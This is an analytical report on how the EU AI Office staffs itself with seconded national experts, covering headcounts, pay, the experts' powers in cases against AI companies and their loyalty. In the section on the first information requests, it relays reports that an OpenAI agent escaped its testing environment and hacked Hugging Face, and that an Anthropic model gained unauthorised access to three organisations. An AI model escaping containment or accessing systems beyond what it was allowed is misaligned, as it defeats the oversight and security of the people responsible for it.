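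The 38 new posts and the 40 or so contract jobs advertised in July 2026 may overlap, since they are similar in number and both are for enforcing the AI Act. Adding them together and expecting almost 80 new people would be a mistake.

### A comparison with the Digital Services Act team

The team that enforces the DSA is a useful comparison because it also belongs to DG CONNECT, supervises some of the same large technology companies and employs a similar mix of lawyers, policy officers and technologists. The Commission has published a breakdown of that team's staff, but not of the AI Office's.

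In 2025 about 138 FTEs worked on the main DSA supervision tasks, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026):

| | FTEs in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and temporary agents | 34 | 25 percent |
| Contract agents | 92 | 67 percent |
| Seconded experts | 12 | 9 percent |

The seconded share is almost the same as in the Digital Omnibus, although one figure counts people who worked during the year and the other is a plan. Together, the two sources suggest that DG CONNECT normally staffs enforcement teams mostly with contract agents, with about one seconded expert for every ten or eleven people.

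The AI Office's share could be higher or lower than 9 percent. Its 2024 request for 20 experts was large for an organisation of its size, and if most of them came and stayed, the share would be well above 9 percent. It could be lower because the AI Office was hardly advertising for seconded experts in the first half of 2026, while the DSA team was still doing so throughout.

The DSA team also shows how far recruitment can fall behind a plan. In May 2025 two members of the European Parliament, Steger and Khan (2025), in *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*, asked about plans to expand the team from 100 people in 2024 to 200 by the end of 2025. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, gave the target as 202 FTEs. The Commission recruited 80 people that year, but later than intended, and 26 of them went to its offices in the member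 states. The 138 FTEs are an average over the year and cover only the tasks that platforms pay for, so the team may have been larger by December, but the target would still have been a poor estimate of the 2025 headcount.

The Commission publishes these figures because the largest platforms pay a yearly fee for their own supervision, and the DSA requires the Commission to account for the costs, including staff. For that purpose, it put the average yearly cost of a seconded expert at €132,180 and of a contract agent at €126,839, which supports the earlier conclusion that seconding an expert saves the EU budget nothing compared with hiring a contract agent. AI companies pay no such fee under the AI Act, so the Commission has no similar duty to publish a breakdown for the AI Office.

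### Estimating the seconded share

The highest plausible number of seconded experts comes from adding up every post that appears in a public notice or plan. There were 20 in the 2024 letter, 1 in A2 in 2022, 1 in A4 in 2025 and 5 in the Digital Omnibus:

20 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 27

27 ÷ 140 = 19 percent

This would be right only if governments had filled every post and all the experts had been in the Office at the same time. The five experts in the Digital Omnibus had probably not arrived by mid-2026. Without them, the maximum is 22 people, or 16 percent.

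The real number is probably a good deal lower. The experts requested in 2024 had initial terms of only one year. An expert who started that autumn needed at least one extension to be there when enforcement of the GPAI rules began in August 2026. Suppose that governments filled half of the 20 posts and that half of those experts had left by mid-2026. Only five would remain:

20 × ½ × ½ = 5

5 ÷ 140 = 4 percent

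The halves are guesses, but they show that 20 advertised posts could yield far fewer seconded experts. If the Office instead had the same proportion of seconded experts as the DSA team or the Digital Omnibus plan, it would have 12 or 13.

| Assumption | Seconded experts | Share of 140 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 2024 posts filled, half of those experts gone | 5 | 4 percent |
| Same proportion as the DSA team | 12 | 9 percent |
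| Same proportion as the Digital Omnibus plan | 13 | 9 percent |
| Every post advertised from 2022 to 2025 filled | 22 | 16 percent |
| The same, plus the five experts in the Digital Omnibus | 27 | 19 percent |

A reasonable range for the seconded share in mid-2026 is therefore 4 to 16 percent, with about 9 percent most likely. These percentages are slightly too high because the total staff was "more than" 140, but another five or ten people would hardly change them.

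The number could be higher, because the Commission can arrange secondments for cost-free experts without a vacancy notice, and because some seconded experts may already have worked in the units that became the AI Office in 2024. But for seconded experts to make up half of the Office, it would need 70 of them, 43 more than all the known posts combined.

The share could be higher in the units that enforce the rules on companies. If all 20 experts from the 2024 call had gone to A2 and A3 and stayed there, and the A2 post from 2022 was also still filled, they would have made up 30 percent of the 71 people in those units:

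21 ÷ 71 = 30 percent

This is very unlikely, because the Commission requested the experts for the Office as a whole and gave it many tasks besides enforcement. If the two units had the same proportion of seconded experts as the DSA team, they would have about six between them. That is enough to matter in a particular case, especially if one of the six is the only person who understands a certain kind of test.

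The share of seconded experts will probably fall in 2027. If the Commission hires 40 contract agents for A2 and A3 and nobody leaves, those units will have 111 people. Seconded experts would then make up about 5 percent of the staff if there are six of them, or 19 percent if there are 21, the unlikely maximum.

### Where to find an exact count

The Commission's personnel department must know the exact number, because every secondment begins with an exchange of letters with a government. Another parliamentary question may be the simplest way to get it. Müller asked about officials working on advanced models and received totals. If a member asked for the number of seconded experts in each unit of the AI Office on a given date, with their countries and home employers, it would be harder for the Commission to reply with a single figure for all staff.

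Budget documents don't always count seconded experts separately. The standard form that the European Commission completed for the Digital Omnibus puts contract agents and seconded experts on one line, with a combined figure of 48. The split into 43 and 5 appears only in footnotes to the cost estimates. DG CONNECT's annual activity reports may also help, but a total for the department would not show the AI Office's share, since the office is only one of its directorates.

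The EU's online staff directory can help identify people, but readers can rarely tell from a job title who employs someone. The Commission asked governments for seconded "legal officers" in 2024 and used the same title for contract agents in 2026. In another vacancy from July 2026, the European Commission (2026) sought a "Legal Officer" for A2 who might join the teams that investigate companies. A researcher would have to check each name against a CV or a ministry's announcement, and would still miss experts whose employers had announced nothing.

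That leaves a request for access to documents, which any EU citizen or resident can make. To protect personal data, the Commission might remove names from the letters authorising each secondment, but the remaining details would be enough to count the experts and see which countries and institutions sent them.

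## Does borrowing experts solve the Office's hiring problem?

Secondment solves only a small part of the problem. It suits lawyers, investigators and policy specialists who already work for a government, because they can join the AI Office without giving up their jobs. It brings in few of the engineers and researchers who know how companies train and test advanced models, since most of them work outside government.

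### Why the Office struggles to hire

The AI Office cannot match what AI companies pay. In autumn 2025, Transformer found that the Office's recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, so this is a good salary by the standards of a university or a ministry, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more to people from the private sector. The gap may have widened since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market. Specialists who own shares in these companies have even less reason to leave for Brussels.

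Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer. The search for a lead scientific adviser took far longer. The Commission already had "dozens of applications" by May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, but the search ended only in July 2026. Few of the applicants may have been suitable, but the Commission had people to choose from.

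Nationality narrows the field further. The Commission says that EU institutions may employ people from outside the EU under certain conditions, as Kroet explains, so Transformer's report that everyone at the Commission must be an EU citizen is slightly too strict. But using this exception can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a job that would have given her a say in fines on large technology companies. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission said it would prefer a European for the scientific adviser post.

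The Office is also under pressure to balance 27 nationalities among the EU citizens it hires. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule requires this and attributed it to an unspoken political wish for a range of perspectives. According to Transformer, the pressure has slowed hiring. Few Europeans have the right skills. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that those who do often move to the United States for higher pay, or live in cities with a larger AI industry than Brussels, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam.

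Since autumn 2025 the Office has filled the two senior posts that were then vacant and added staff, though more slowly than it had planned. According to Uuk, the New York Times found in September 2026 that shortages of staff and money were still hampering enforcement of the AI Act.

### What secondment changes

For a civil servant, secondment largely removes the problem of pay. The salaries that Transformer found come to roughly €46,000 to €101,000. An expert who earns €50,000 at a ministry more than 500 km from Brussels keeps that salary and receives almost €70,000 a year in allowances:

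€50,000 + €70,000 = €120,000

This is more than the top of the advertised range, although the expert usually pays national tax on the salary and must cover the cost of living away from home. A private company cannot normally lend staff to the Commission, so a researcher at an AI company would first have to work for a public body for a year, on a public salary, and then persuade a government to forward the application. Secondment therefore raises pay mainly for people whom AI companies were not trying to hire.

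Borrowing experts is not obviously faster than ordinary recruitment. In 2024 the Commission asked governments for experts in mid-May and planned for them to start by the end of September, at most four and a half months later. For the innovation policy post it readvertised in December 2025, it allowed between three and a half and six and a half months, in addition to the time lost on the first attempt. But waiting is easier for a seconded expert, who still has a job and a salary, than for someone applying for a contract, who may be unemployed or have another offer that expires.

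The nationality rules for secondment are slightly wider and admit Swiss and Norwegian citizens, for example, but vacancy notices often exclude these candidates. British and American specialists need a special exception. Secondment does not ease the pressure for a balance between countries. The Commission has a written duty to aim for one when it plans secondments, so the constraint is more formal than the one Baneth described.

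Secondment probably helps most with recruiting people who don't want to settle in Brussels. Moving there for two years, with a job to return to, is a much smaller decision than leaving a career in Paris or Amsterdam for a fixed-term contract. Some good specialists would never apply to the Commission but might agree to a secondment if their employer suggested it. But the employer has to be willing, and the AI Office would most like to borrow a ministry's best AI specialist, whom the ministry most needs to keep.

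The kind of experience seconded experts have matters as much as their number. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. That team had a larger staff and could draw on years of experience enforcing EU competition law. National competition and data protection authorities employ people with similar experience, who have demanded documents from reluctant companies and built cases that had to stand up in court. Such an investigator could be useful to unit A2, Regulation and Compliance, almost at once.

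Unit A3, AI Safety, needs people who can test the most advanced models, and governments have far fewer of them to lend. This is partly because the AI Act allows only the AI Office to enforce the rules on GPAI models (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026), so national regulators have little occasion to learn how to examine such models. Some public research institutes and universities have the skills, but they can lend staff only as exceptions to the normal rule. According to Lawfare, very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess these models, so the Office cannot easily buy the work from outside either.

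Seconded experts take what they learn in Brussels with them when they leave, usually after four years at most. Contract agents leave too, sometimes sooner. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to Transformer. The Office at least knows the latest date a seconded expert will leave and can arrange a handover, unless the home employer recalls the expert early. But if the Office relied mainly on secondment, it would have to keep training new people in methods that are changing quickly.

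### The cost to national authorities

National governments need AI specialists to enforce their share of the AI Act. Their market surveillance authorities check AI systems already on the market, and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. The Members' Research Service explains that separate authorities may do this for financial institutions or law enforcement. A single country may therefore need specialists at several authorities.

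Each EU country had to name a single point of contact for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of one, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's think tank. The other 19 were seven months late with what is mostly an administrative step. This figure is only a rough guide to staffing, because a country can name a contact point without hiring any AI specialists, or miss the deadline despite already having a capable team.

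The AI omnibus gave national authorities some relief in 2026 by making two changes. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the European Commission announced. It also expanded the AI Office's supervision of AI systems that run on their provider's own model. If a national authority no longer has to supervise a company's chatbot, an expert it lends to the Office is partly following work that has moved there.

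The delay may also lead to a shortage in 2027. National authorities will have to recruit that year to be ready for December, while the Commission expects to fill about 40 contract jobs in A2 and A3. Both will be looking for lawyers and technologists who understand AI and will accept a public-sector salary.

Across the EU, secondment takes very few people away from national authorities. If the AI Office has 12 or 13 seconded experts, as seems most likely, that is fewer than one for every two member states. The Office's ordinary recruitment could easily do national authorities more damage, because a regulator who accepts a contract in Brussels usually has no obligation to return, whereas a seconded expert remains an employee of the authority at home. A government worried about losing its specialists might therefore rather lend one for two years than see that person resign.

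Lending an expert can leave a national authority better off. An expert who has worked on GPAI cases comes home knowing what documents a model provider can supply, how the Office tests a model, and whom to ask when a national case depends on the model underneath a product. A small authority would find it hard to teach this itself. The authority benefits only if the expert returns to a job that uses this knowledge, which the secondment rules do not guarantee. The expert may stay in Brussels on a Commission contract or leave for a company. Outsiders cannot tell how often each happens.

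The length of a secondment determines whether the AI Office or the expert's national authority gains more. An expert who arrived in autumn 2024 and stayed for two years would have gone home in autumn 2026, in time to help prepare for the high-risk rules. An expert who stayed for the normal maximum of four years would return in autumn 2028, after all of those rules had begun to apply. A national authority that is still building its team therefore has good reason to refuse the extensions that the AI Office has good reason to request.

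### How the UK hires

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, grew much faster than the AI Office by hiring directly. The comparison below uses figures Transformer gathered in autumn 2025, with the EU's staff numbers updated using Pisonero Hernández.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | More than 140 in mid-2026 | About 250 in August 2025 |
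| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in AI Safety, and some in other units | About 90 |
| Funding | €46.5 million | £100 million at its start |
| Pay | Fixed EU scales | Can exceed normal civil service pay |
| Nationality | EU citizens, with exceptions | Nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs |
| Main task | Enforcing the AI Act, as well as funding and policy | Research and testing, with no equivalent law to enforce |

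Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, told Transformer that the institute works like "great startups within government". The British government freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy, so the institute can deal directly with three obstacles the AI Office faces: low pay, slow procedures and a narrow choice of nationalities. Secondment deals with these obstacles only for people who already work in the public sector.

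The Commission could not simply copy this. Its pay scales are part of EU law, and a foreign national who helped prepare a fine on an American company might attract the same criticism as Scott Morton. AISI also has an easier job in one respect, because it doesn't need lawyers to defend decisions against companies in court. But the difference in tasks doesn't easily explain the difference in technical staff, since the AI Office has to test the same models and then act on the results with perhaps half as many technical people.

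### Calls for more staff

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, set the best-known target. In December 2024, his *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put the Office's staff at about 85, with only around 30 working on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people on that work within a year. Politis reported that the two enforcement units had 71 staff by July 2026. If the two figures cover roughly the same work, that is more than double the 30 he counted, but little more than a third of his target.

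Another common figure is 160 people by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website, attributes it to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The figure seems to have originated in a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare credits as the source. The report found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. The letter may have repeated that recommendation, or AI Founders may have confused the two documents. The Czech article also gives 36 as the size of the whole EU enforcement team, but that is the size of one unit.

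Other accounts of what is apparently the same letter describe a different main demand. CERNAI, a research centre whose director signed it, says the signatories asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over the riskiest GPAI models. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, as saying that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". More staff would help, but the Commission could start using its powers with the people it has.

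The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. Its nearest answer is Henna Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller's parliamentary question about the EU's technical capacity. Pisonero Hernández reported that she gave the staff totals and pointed to the cybersecurity backgrounds of people in AI Safety and to support from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen did not say how many people the Office needs.

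The Commission has also announced more jobs. McNeil reported on 31 July 2026 that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies. This matches the number of new posts in the Commission's 2025 staffing plan, so the Commission may fill them only over time. According to Uuk, Voss was still dissatisfied that autumn, saying that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

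Even if A2 and A3 grow to 111 people in 2027, they will be 49 short of Pour Demain's recommendation. To close that gap through secondment, governments would have to lend about four times as many experts as the whole Office probably has on secondment now. If the Office wants to catch up with AISI, most of the 49 would also need skills in testing models, and governments find people with those skills the hardest to supply.

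## What may a seconded expert do in a case against an AI company?

A seconded expert may do most of the work on a case against an AI company, including testing the model and drafting the documents. But the expert may not take or sign a decision, negotiate alone with the company or manage the team. In practice, an expert's influence depends on how well the officials who approve the work can check it.

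### Limits on the expert's tasks

The limits come from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), the same Decision that sets experts' allowances and length of stay. Under recital 5, experts acting alone do not exercise the Commission's powers unless the Director-General of their department (for the AI Office, the head of DG CONNECT) authorises them in writing. Article 6 contains the detailed rules:

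- The expert assists officials and temporary agents, and may not do a manager's work, even as a stand-in for an absent superior.
- The expert attends outside meetings in a delegation led by an official or temporary agent. An expert who goes alone may only observe or exchange information.
- The expert may never, alone, negotiate for the Commission or commit it to anything.
- The Commission alone approves the results of the expert's work and signs any official documents that come out of it.

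As an exception to the rule on meetings, the Director-General can give an expert a written mandate to attend one alone. The Director-General must first make sure there is no potential conflict of interest and tell the expert in writing what position to take. Someone else in the department can grant the mandate if the Director-General delegates the power. An expert with a mandate could visit a company and explain what access the AI Office needs to test a model, but could not agree to less access.

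In court, an expert may represent the Commission as co-agent, which means jointly with an official.

The rule on delegations may be awkward for the AI Office, which relies heavily on contract agents. Read literally, the rule does not allow a contract agent to lead a delegation that includes a seconded expert. For the two to meet a company's engineers together, they would need an official or temporary agent with them, or the expert would need a mandate.

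An expert may still give an opinion. Article 7 requires experts to advise their superiors based on their professional knowledge, and the Commission borrows them largely for that advice.

### Who decides at each step

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on GPAI models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* on Springlex, a website that reproduces the Act. The articles on individual powers name either the Commission or the Office, but this makes no legal difference. The Commission's internal rules determine who signs, but a seconded expert cannot.

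| Step | Who formally decides | What a seconded expert could do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (Article 89) | The AI Office | Read documents and complaints, follow incidents, suggest a case |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | Draft the questions, analyse the answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the AI Board; the Commission requests access to the model | Design and run tests, examine source code, write up the results |
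| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The Commission | Judge whether a proposed fix would work, draft the measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission, after hearing the company | Draft technical findings, analyse the company's reply |
| Appeal | The Court of Justice of the EU | Represent the Commission jointly with an official |

A case can begin with the Office's monitoring, which includes checking whether companies follow the codes of practice they have signed. It can also begin with an alert from the Scientific Panel, or with a complaint under *Article 89* of the Act (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) from a company that builds products on someone else's model.

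The Office prefers to start with talks. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice, and it had held them with providers for about a year before its enforcement powers began. A seconded expert can prepare for these talks and take part in them, but normally only if an official or temporary agent leads the Commission's side.

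### The first requests for information

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. It must also warn the company of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of GPAI models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". A company that ignores such a request still risks a fine. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

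Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Nemko Digital, an AI compliance consultancy, lists the main security topics in *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen also mentioned copyright in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but did not name the companies.

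According to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Ukrainian news report, the Commission at first would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, but confirmed it was in contact with both about cybersecurity. In October, Euronews reported that the Office had sent both companies requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, describes the incidents behind the requests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. These topics match Nemko Digital's list, so the two companies probably received theirs in August with the others.

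The Commission has not said who wrote the questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether seconded experts helped. If they did, their wording could have affected what the Office learned. A company will answer yes if asked whether it protects its model against theft, but its answers can reveal a weakness if the Office asks how many employees could copy the model and when the company last hired someone to test its security by trying to steal it.

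Staff then have to decide which answers are good enough. The AI Safety unit had about 40 people that summer, barely more than one for each company that received a request. Even one or two seconded experts could therefore provide much of the attention that a company got.

Bot Mutiny noted that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents at all. A seconded lawyer could also write a memo on that question, and an official would decide whether to rely on it.

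### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies when its answers are not enough. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which lets member states comment officially before testing begins. The Commission may then demand access to the model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include source code, the computers that run the model, and the model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone would need them to copy it. The Commission can ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. These rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future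 of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

A seconded expert could run these tests without a mandate, because running a test is not an outside meeting. The Commission also does not have to appoint the expert as an "independent expert", the Regulation's term for an outside evaluator. The Commission must check an outside evaluator's links with AI companies, and the company can object to the appointment. The Regulation does not mention seconded experts and gives the company no similar right to object to people who work inside the Office.

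### Corrective measures and fines

If a company breaks the rules or its model seems too dangerous, the Commission can ask it to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. On 11 September 2026, while the first requests were still under way, spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall "in extreme cases", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

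Under Article 93 of the AI Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the case. A seconded expert could advise whether the commitments would reduce the risk. If the expert wrongly thought they would, the Commission might close a case it should have pursued.

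In an urgent case, the Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. It needs only initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage, for example to health. Officials would have little time to check the technical evidence, so they would have to rely heavily on whoever understood it.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, under *Article 101* of the AI Act. The company gets at least 21 days and can submit up to 50 pages, plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed, but has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. The company can therefore challenge the methods in an expert's test report if the findings cite it, but will probably never see an internal memo that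 the expert wrote to advise a colleague.

A seconded expert may have left by the time the Court of Justice reviews a fine, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. A secondment normally lasts four years at most, while the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The Office therefore needs a written record of how an expert tested a model, clear enough for someone else to defend in court.

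### Example: an expert on cyberattacks

Suppose a national cybersecurity agency lends the AI Office a specialist in breaking into computer networks. The expert joins a case team in the AI Safety unit. A company has told the Office that its new model is unlikely to carry out a cyberattack without human help, and the team is not convinced.

The expert drafts follow-up questions, which the head of unit approves and the Commission sends. The answers are vague, so the Office consults the AI Board and the Commission demands access to the model. The expert then builds a simulated company network and lets the model attack it.

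The model breaks in on 5 percent of attempts. If each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 percent

In a hundred attempts it is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99 percent

All three percentages are correct, but they give very different impressions of the model. The expert thinks a real attacker would keep trying, and so puts 99 percent at the top of the report. Another specialist might expect the victim to notice the first few failures and block the attacker, and would put 5 percent there. The expert has also decided how well to defend the simulated network, which could change the result just as much.

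The report goes to an official with a legal background, who has to judge whether there is a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. That is the condition for demanding measures to reduce the risk after an evaluation. The official makes this decision, but the expert's choices have largely determined what there is to decide. The official can ask why the expert chose a hundred attempts, but may not be able to tell whether the simulated network was realistic.

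Later, the company offers to block certain requests to the model if the Office stops asking for the model's weights. On the call, the expert can tell the official leading the delegation that users could easily get around the block. The expert cannot accept the offer or make a counter-offer, and cannot take over the delegation if the official falls ill.

A good team would catch many of the expert's mistakes. Other technologists in the unit could repeat the test with different settings, and the lead scientific adviser could review the method. The company also has a strong reason to look for errors, and it can challenge a fine in court.

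These checks work much less well when an expert is too lenient. If the expert had accepted the company's first answer, colleagues might have had no test to repeat, and the company would hardly have complained. A business that had complained about the model has a right to comment before the Commission closes formal proceedings, but only if the Commission has opened them. Advising that there is no case to pursue may be the easiest way for a seconded expert to affect the outcome, whether the advice is honest or not.

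### What the job descriptions include

The European Commission has advertised for seconded experts to work on enforcement, though not recently. The clearest evidence is its 2024 notice for a policy specialist, one of the 20 experts it requested that year. The tasks included joining "multi-disciplinary case-teams" to detect, investigate and analyse possible infringements. The expert might also request documents and corrective measures, evaluate models, and help with joint investigations with member states.

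Some of this seems to go further than the 2008 Decision allows, because an expert acting alone cannot request documents or measures. The notice itself makes the job subject to the Decision and puts the expert under the supervision of a head of unit or team leader. In practice, the expert would prepare a request for the Commission to sign.

| Advertisement | Terms | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Policy specialist, AI Office, May 2024 | Secondment | Enforcement and policy, including investigations |
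| Unit A4, AI Office, late 2025 | Secondment | Innovation policy |
| Unit B1, IT department (DIGIT), May 2026 | Secondment | Security of the Commission's own AI |
| Units A2 and A3, AI Office, July 2026 | Contract agents | Enforcement, including investigations and model tests |

The European Commission's 2026 call for contract agents uses almost the same words about case teams for its legal officers and technology specialists. Going by this wording, a seconded policy specialist recruited in 2024 and a contract lawyer recruited in 2027 could investigate the same company together. But the contract call is more specialised, covering people who know how to protect model weights, attack a system to find its weaknesses or assess a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Office is now looking for someone very like the cybersecurity expert in the example, whom it would pay itself.

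The later secondment posts have little to do with AI companies' compliance. One, in the European Commission's unit A4, covers innovation policy. The expert in that post might learn what other governments think about AI policy, but would have no obvious reason to see a company's confidential files.

The "AI Cybersecurity Policy Officer" post that the European Commission advertised in DIGIT gives its holder no role in the AI Office's cases. DIGIT is a separate department from DG CONNECT, and the listed tasks are internal. The expert would help the Commission follow the AI Act when it uses AI itself, check the security of its IT projects and draft technical documents for its purchases. The post is easy to mistake for one supervising companies such as OpenAI because the advertisement describes work on the Act "especially in relation to general-purpose AI models".

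Three secondment notices are too few to prove a change of policy, and an expert who arrived in 2024 may still be investigating companies.

### Trade secrets and security clearance

An expert on a case team may see information that would be very valuable to a competitor. The AI Act protects it through a general duty of confidentiality, which binds the Commission and anyone else involved in applying the Act, including seconded experts as much as officials. The duty covers trade secrets and source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). It also extends to inspections, investigations and national security (*Article 78 Confidentiality*, another copy of the text).

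The 2008 Decision also bars experts from disclosing what they learn at work without authorisation, unless it is already public. This applies even to disclosure to their home employer, from which they also may not take instructions. If an expert breaks the disclosure rule, the Commission can end the secondment. Any further disciplinary action would presumably have to come from the home employer, which might be the body that received the information.

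Security clearance is a background check that allows a person to handle classified government information, which does not normally include a company's trade secrets. Under the Decision, an expert needs clearance only if the department considers that its work calls for special security precautions, and the expert must then have it before starting.

The AI Office's secondment notices from 2024 and 2025 require security clearance only for staff posted to EU delegations abroad. The jobs were in Brussels, so experts could apparently start without it. When the 2024 experts were due to arrive, the Office would not be able to demand a model's weights for about another two years. DG CONNECT may have introduced stricter checks since then, but it has not published any for seconded experts. An expert from a cybersecurity agency may well have a national clearance already, while a lawyer from an economics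 ministry may not.

The power to switch off a company's logging makes the Commission's own security more important. Without logs, the company cannot watch the tests and adjust its behaviour, but it also might not notice if a tester copied something. Only the Commission's records would show who had used the access and what they had done with it.

Experts also remember what they learned after they go home. The Decision requires former experts to remain loyal to the EU and to show "integrity and discretion" in later jobs, with no fixed time limit. The 2026 Regulation sets a more specific rule for outside lawyers and technical advisers who see the Commission's unredacted files on a company's behalf. If one of them goes to work for that company or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission must be told promptly. The Decision has no such reporting rule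 for seconded experts.

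## Do seconded experts act for their home governments?

Seconded experts seldom seem to take orders from home, but many stay in regular contact with their old ministries and bring a national way of thinking to their work. The evidence comes mostly from surveys conducted across the Commission years before the AI Office existed. A Hungarian case from the 2010s suggests how a government might abuse the scheme, though it did not involve AI.

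### The duty of loyalty

The European Commission's Decision *Laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) governs every secondment. Article 7 requires experts to act solely in the EU's interest and to work objectively and impartially. They may not ask for or accept instructions from anyone outside the Commission, including their own government. An expert who asks their home ministry what to do about a case breaks this rule even if the ministry never answers.

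Experts must also stay out of any matter in which a personal interest, especially a family or financial one, could impair their independence. If such a matter comes up, the expert must tell the head of unit, who can reassign the work. Wanting a promotion at home is a personal interest in the ordinary sense, but the Commission could hardly treat it as disqualifying, because most seconded experts presumably want one.

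The scheme still gives experts reasons to please their home government. The government forwarded their application, and their employer pays them, can recall them and will probably decide what job they return to. In *Bridge-Builders or Bridgeheads in Brussels?*, Suvarierol and van den Berg quote a Dutch expert who was careful about criticising the Netherlands for this reason. But the expert had also noticed that anyone who sounded like a Dutch representative lost authority in the Commission.

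### What surveys of seconded experts found

Much of the detailed evidence comes from two groups of experts, one mostly Nordic and the other Dutch. In 2004 the Norwegian political scientist Jarle Trondal sent a questionnaire to 125 seconded experts. He received 71 replies, including 36 from Swedes and 20 from Norwegians, and interviewed 22 experts in depth. *Governing at the Frontier of the European Commission* (Trondal, 2005) gives the full results, and *West European Politics* published a version the next year (Trondal, 2006).

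Only 3 percent of these experts strongly agreed that they put forward proposals in the best interests of their own country, while 87 percent strongly agreed that they did so in the best interests of the EU. Trondal also asked them about other seconded experts, which may be a better question, since people report a colleague's bias more easily than their own. Six percent strongly agreed that the others acted as government representatives, but another 33 percent chose the middle answer instead of disagreeing.

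*The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, 2008) combines the Nordic survey with two Dutch surveys, one of current experts and one of former experts. It also draws on 50 interviews. It gives a total of 169 survey respondents, but this seems to include all 51 former Dutch experts who were contacted. According to Suvarierol and van den Berg, only 44 of them replied, which would make the real total 162.

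| | Mostly Nordic experts | Current Dutch experts | Former Dutch experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel loyal to the Commission as a whole | 69 percent | 70 percent | 42 percent |
| Feel loyal to their national government | 5 percent | 13 percent | 45 percent |
| Feel loyal to their home ministry | No figure | 73 percent | 77 percent |
| Think seconded experts act as independent experts | 74 percent | 94 percent | 86 percent |
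| Think seconded experts act as member-state representatives | 6 percent | 2 percent | 7 percent |

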